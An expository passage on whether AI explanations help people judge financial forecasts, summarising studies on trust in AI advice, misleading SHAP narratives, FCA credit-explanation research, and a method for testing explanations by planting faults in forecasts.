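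Financial knowledge may not protect people from misplaced trust. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, found that the link between trusting the advice and intending to rely on it was slightly stronger among people who knew more about finance. Relying on advice they trust is sensible if the advice is good, but their stated intentions cannot show whether it is.

A fluent explanation can also hide a faulty forecast. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives explaining SHAP values for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human readers. The narratives did not significantly improve the readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, a narrative about a different week raised the readers' confidence almost as much as the right one, though that increase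 was just short of statistical significance.

In another task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the past electricity figures so that the forecasts were unreliable. The readers spotted 30% of these cases when they had no narrative and 15% when they had one. The narratives described the SHAP values of the corrupted data as if they made sense. People may react differently, and newer language models might detect the problem, but a narrative about a market model with a broken data feed could sound just as plausible.

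The closest evidence from real consumers is about credit. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether explanations helped people spot errors in lending decisions, and found in *Credit where credit is due* (2025) that the effect depended on the type of error. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data used made incorrect inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic. To help reviewers catch bad data, a fund may therefore need a different display from the one that explains the model's reasoning.

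### Testing explanations inside a firm

The CFA Institute warns that users often trust AI explanations uncritically. It describes an alternative called "evaluative AI", which gives the user evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of a recommendation. For the example stock, the manager would see the case for buying, based on momentum, beside the case against, based on valuation, and then decide. A firm would have to test whether this leads to better trades.

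Trading results are a slow way to test whether an explanation improves decisions. If it raised the share of correct decisions from 50% to 53%, a firm would need more than 4,000 independent decisions with the explanation and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level. For a faster test, the firm can plant faults in some forecasts, such as an old price, a wrong unit or a reversed sign, mix them with sound forecasts, and show the explanation to only half the reviewers. If the explanation raised the share of faults they caught from 30% to 60%, about 40 faulty cases in each group would be enough for the same chance of detecting the improvement. The test must include sound forecasts because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.
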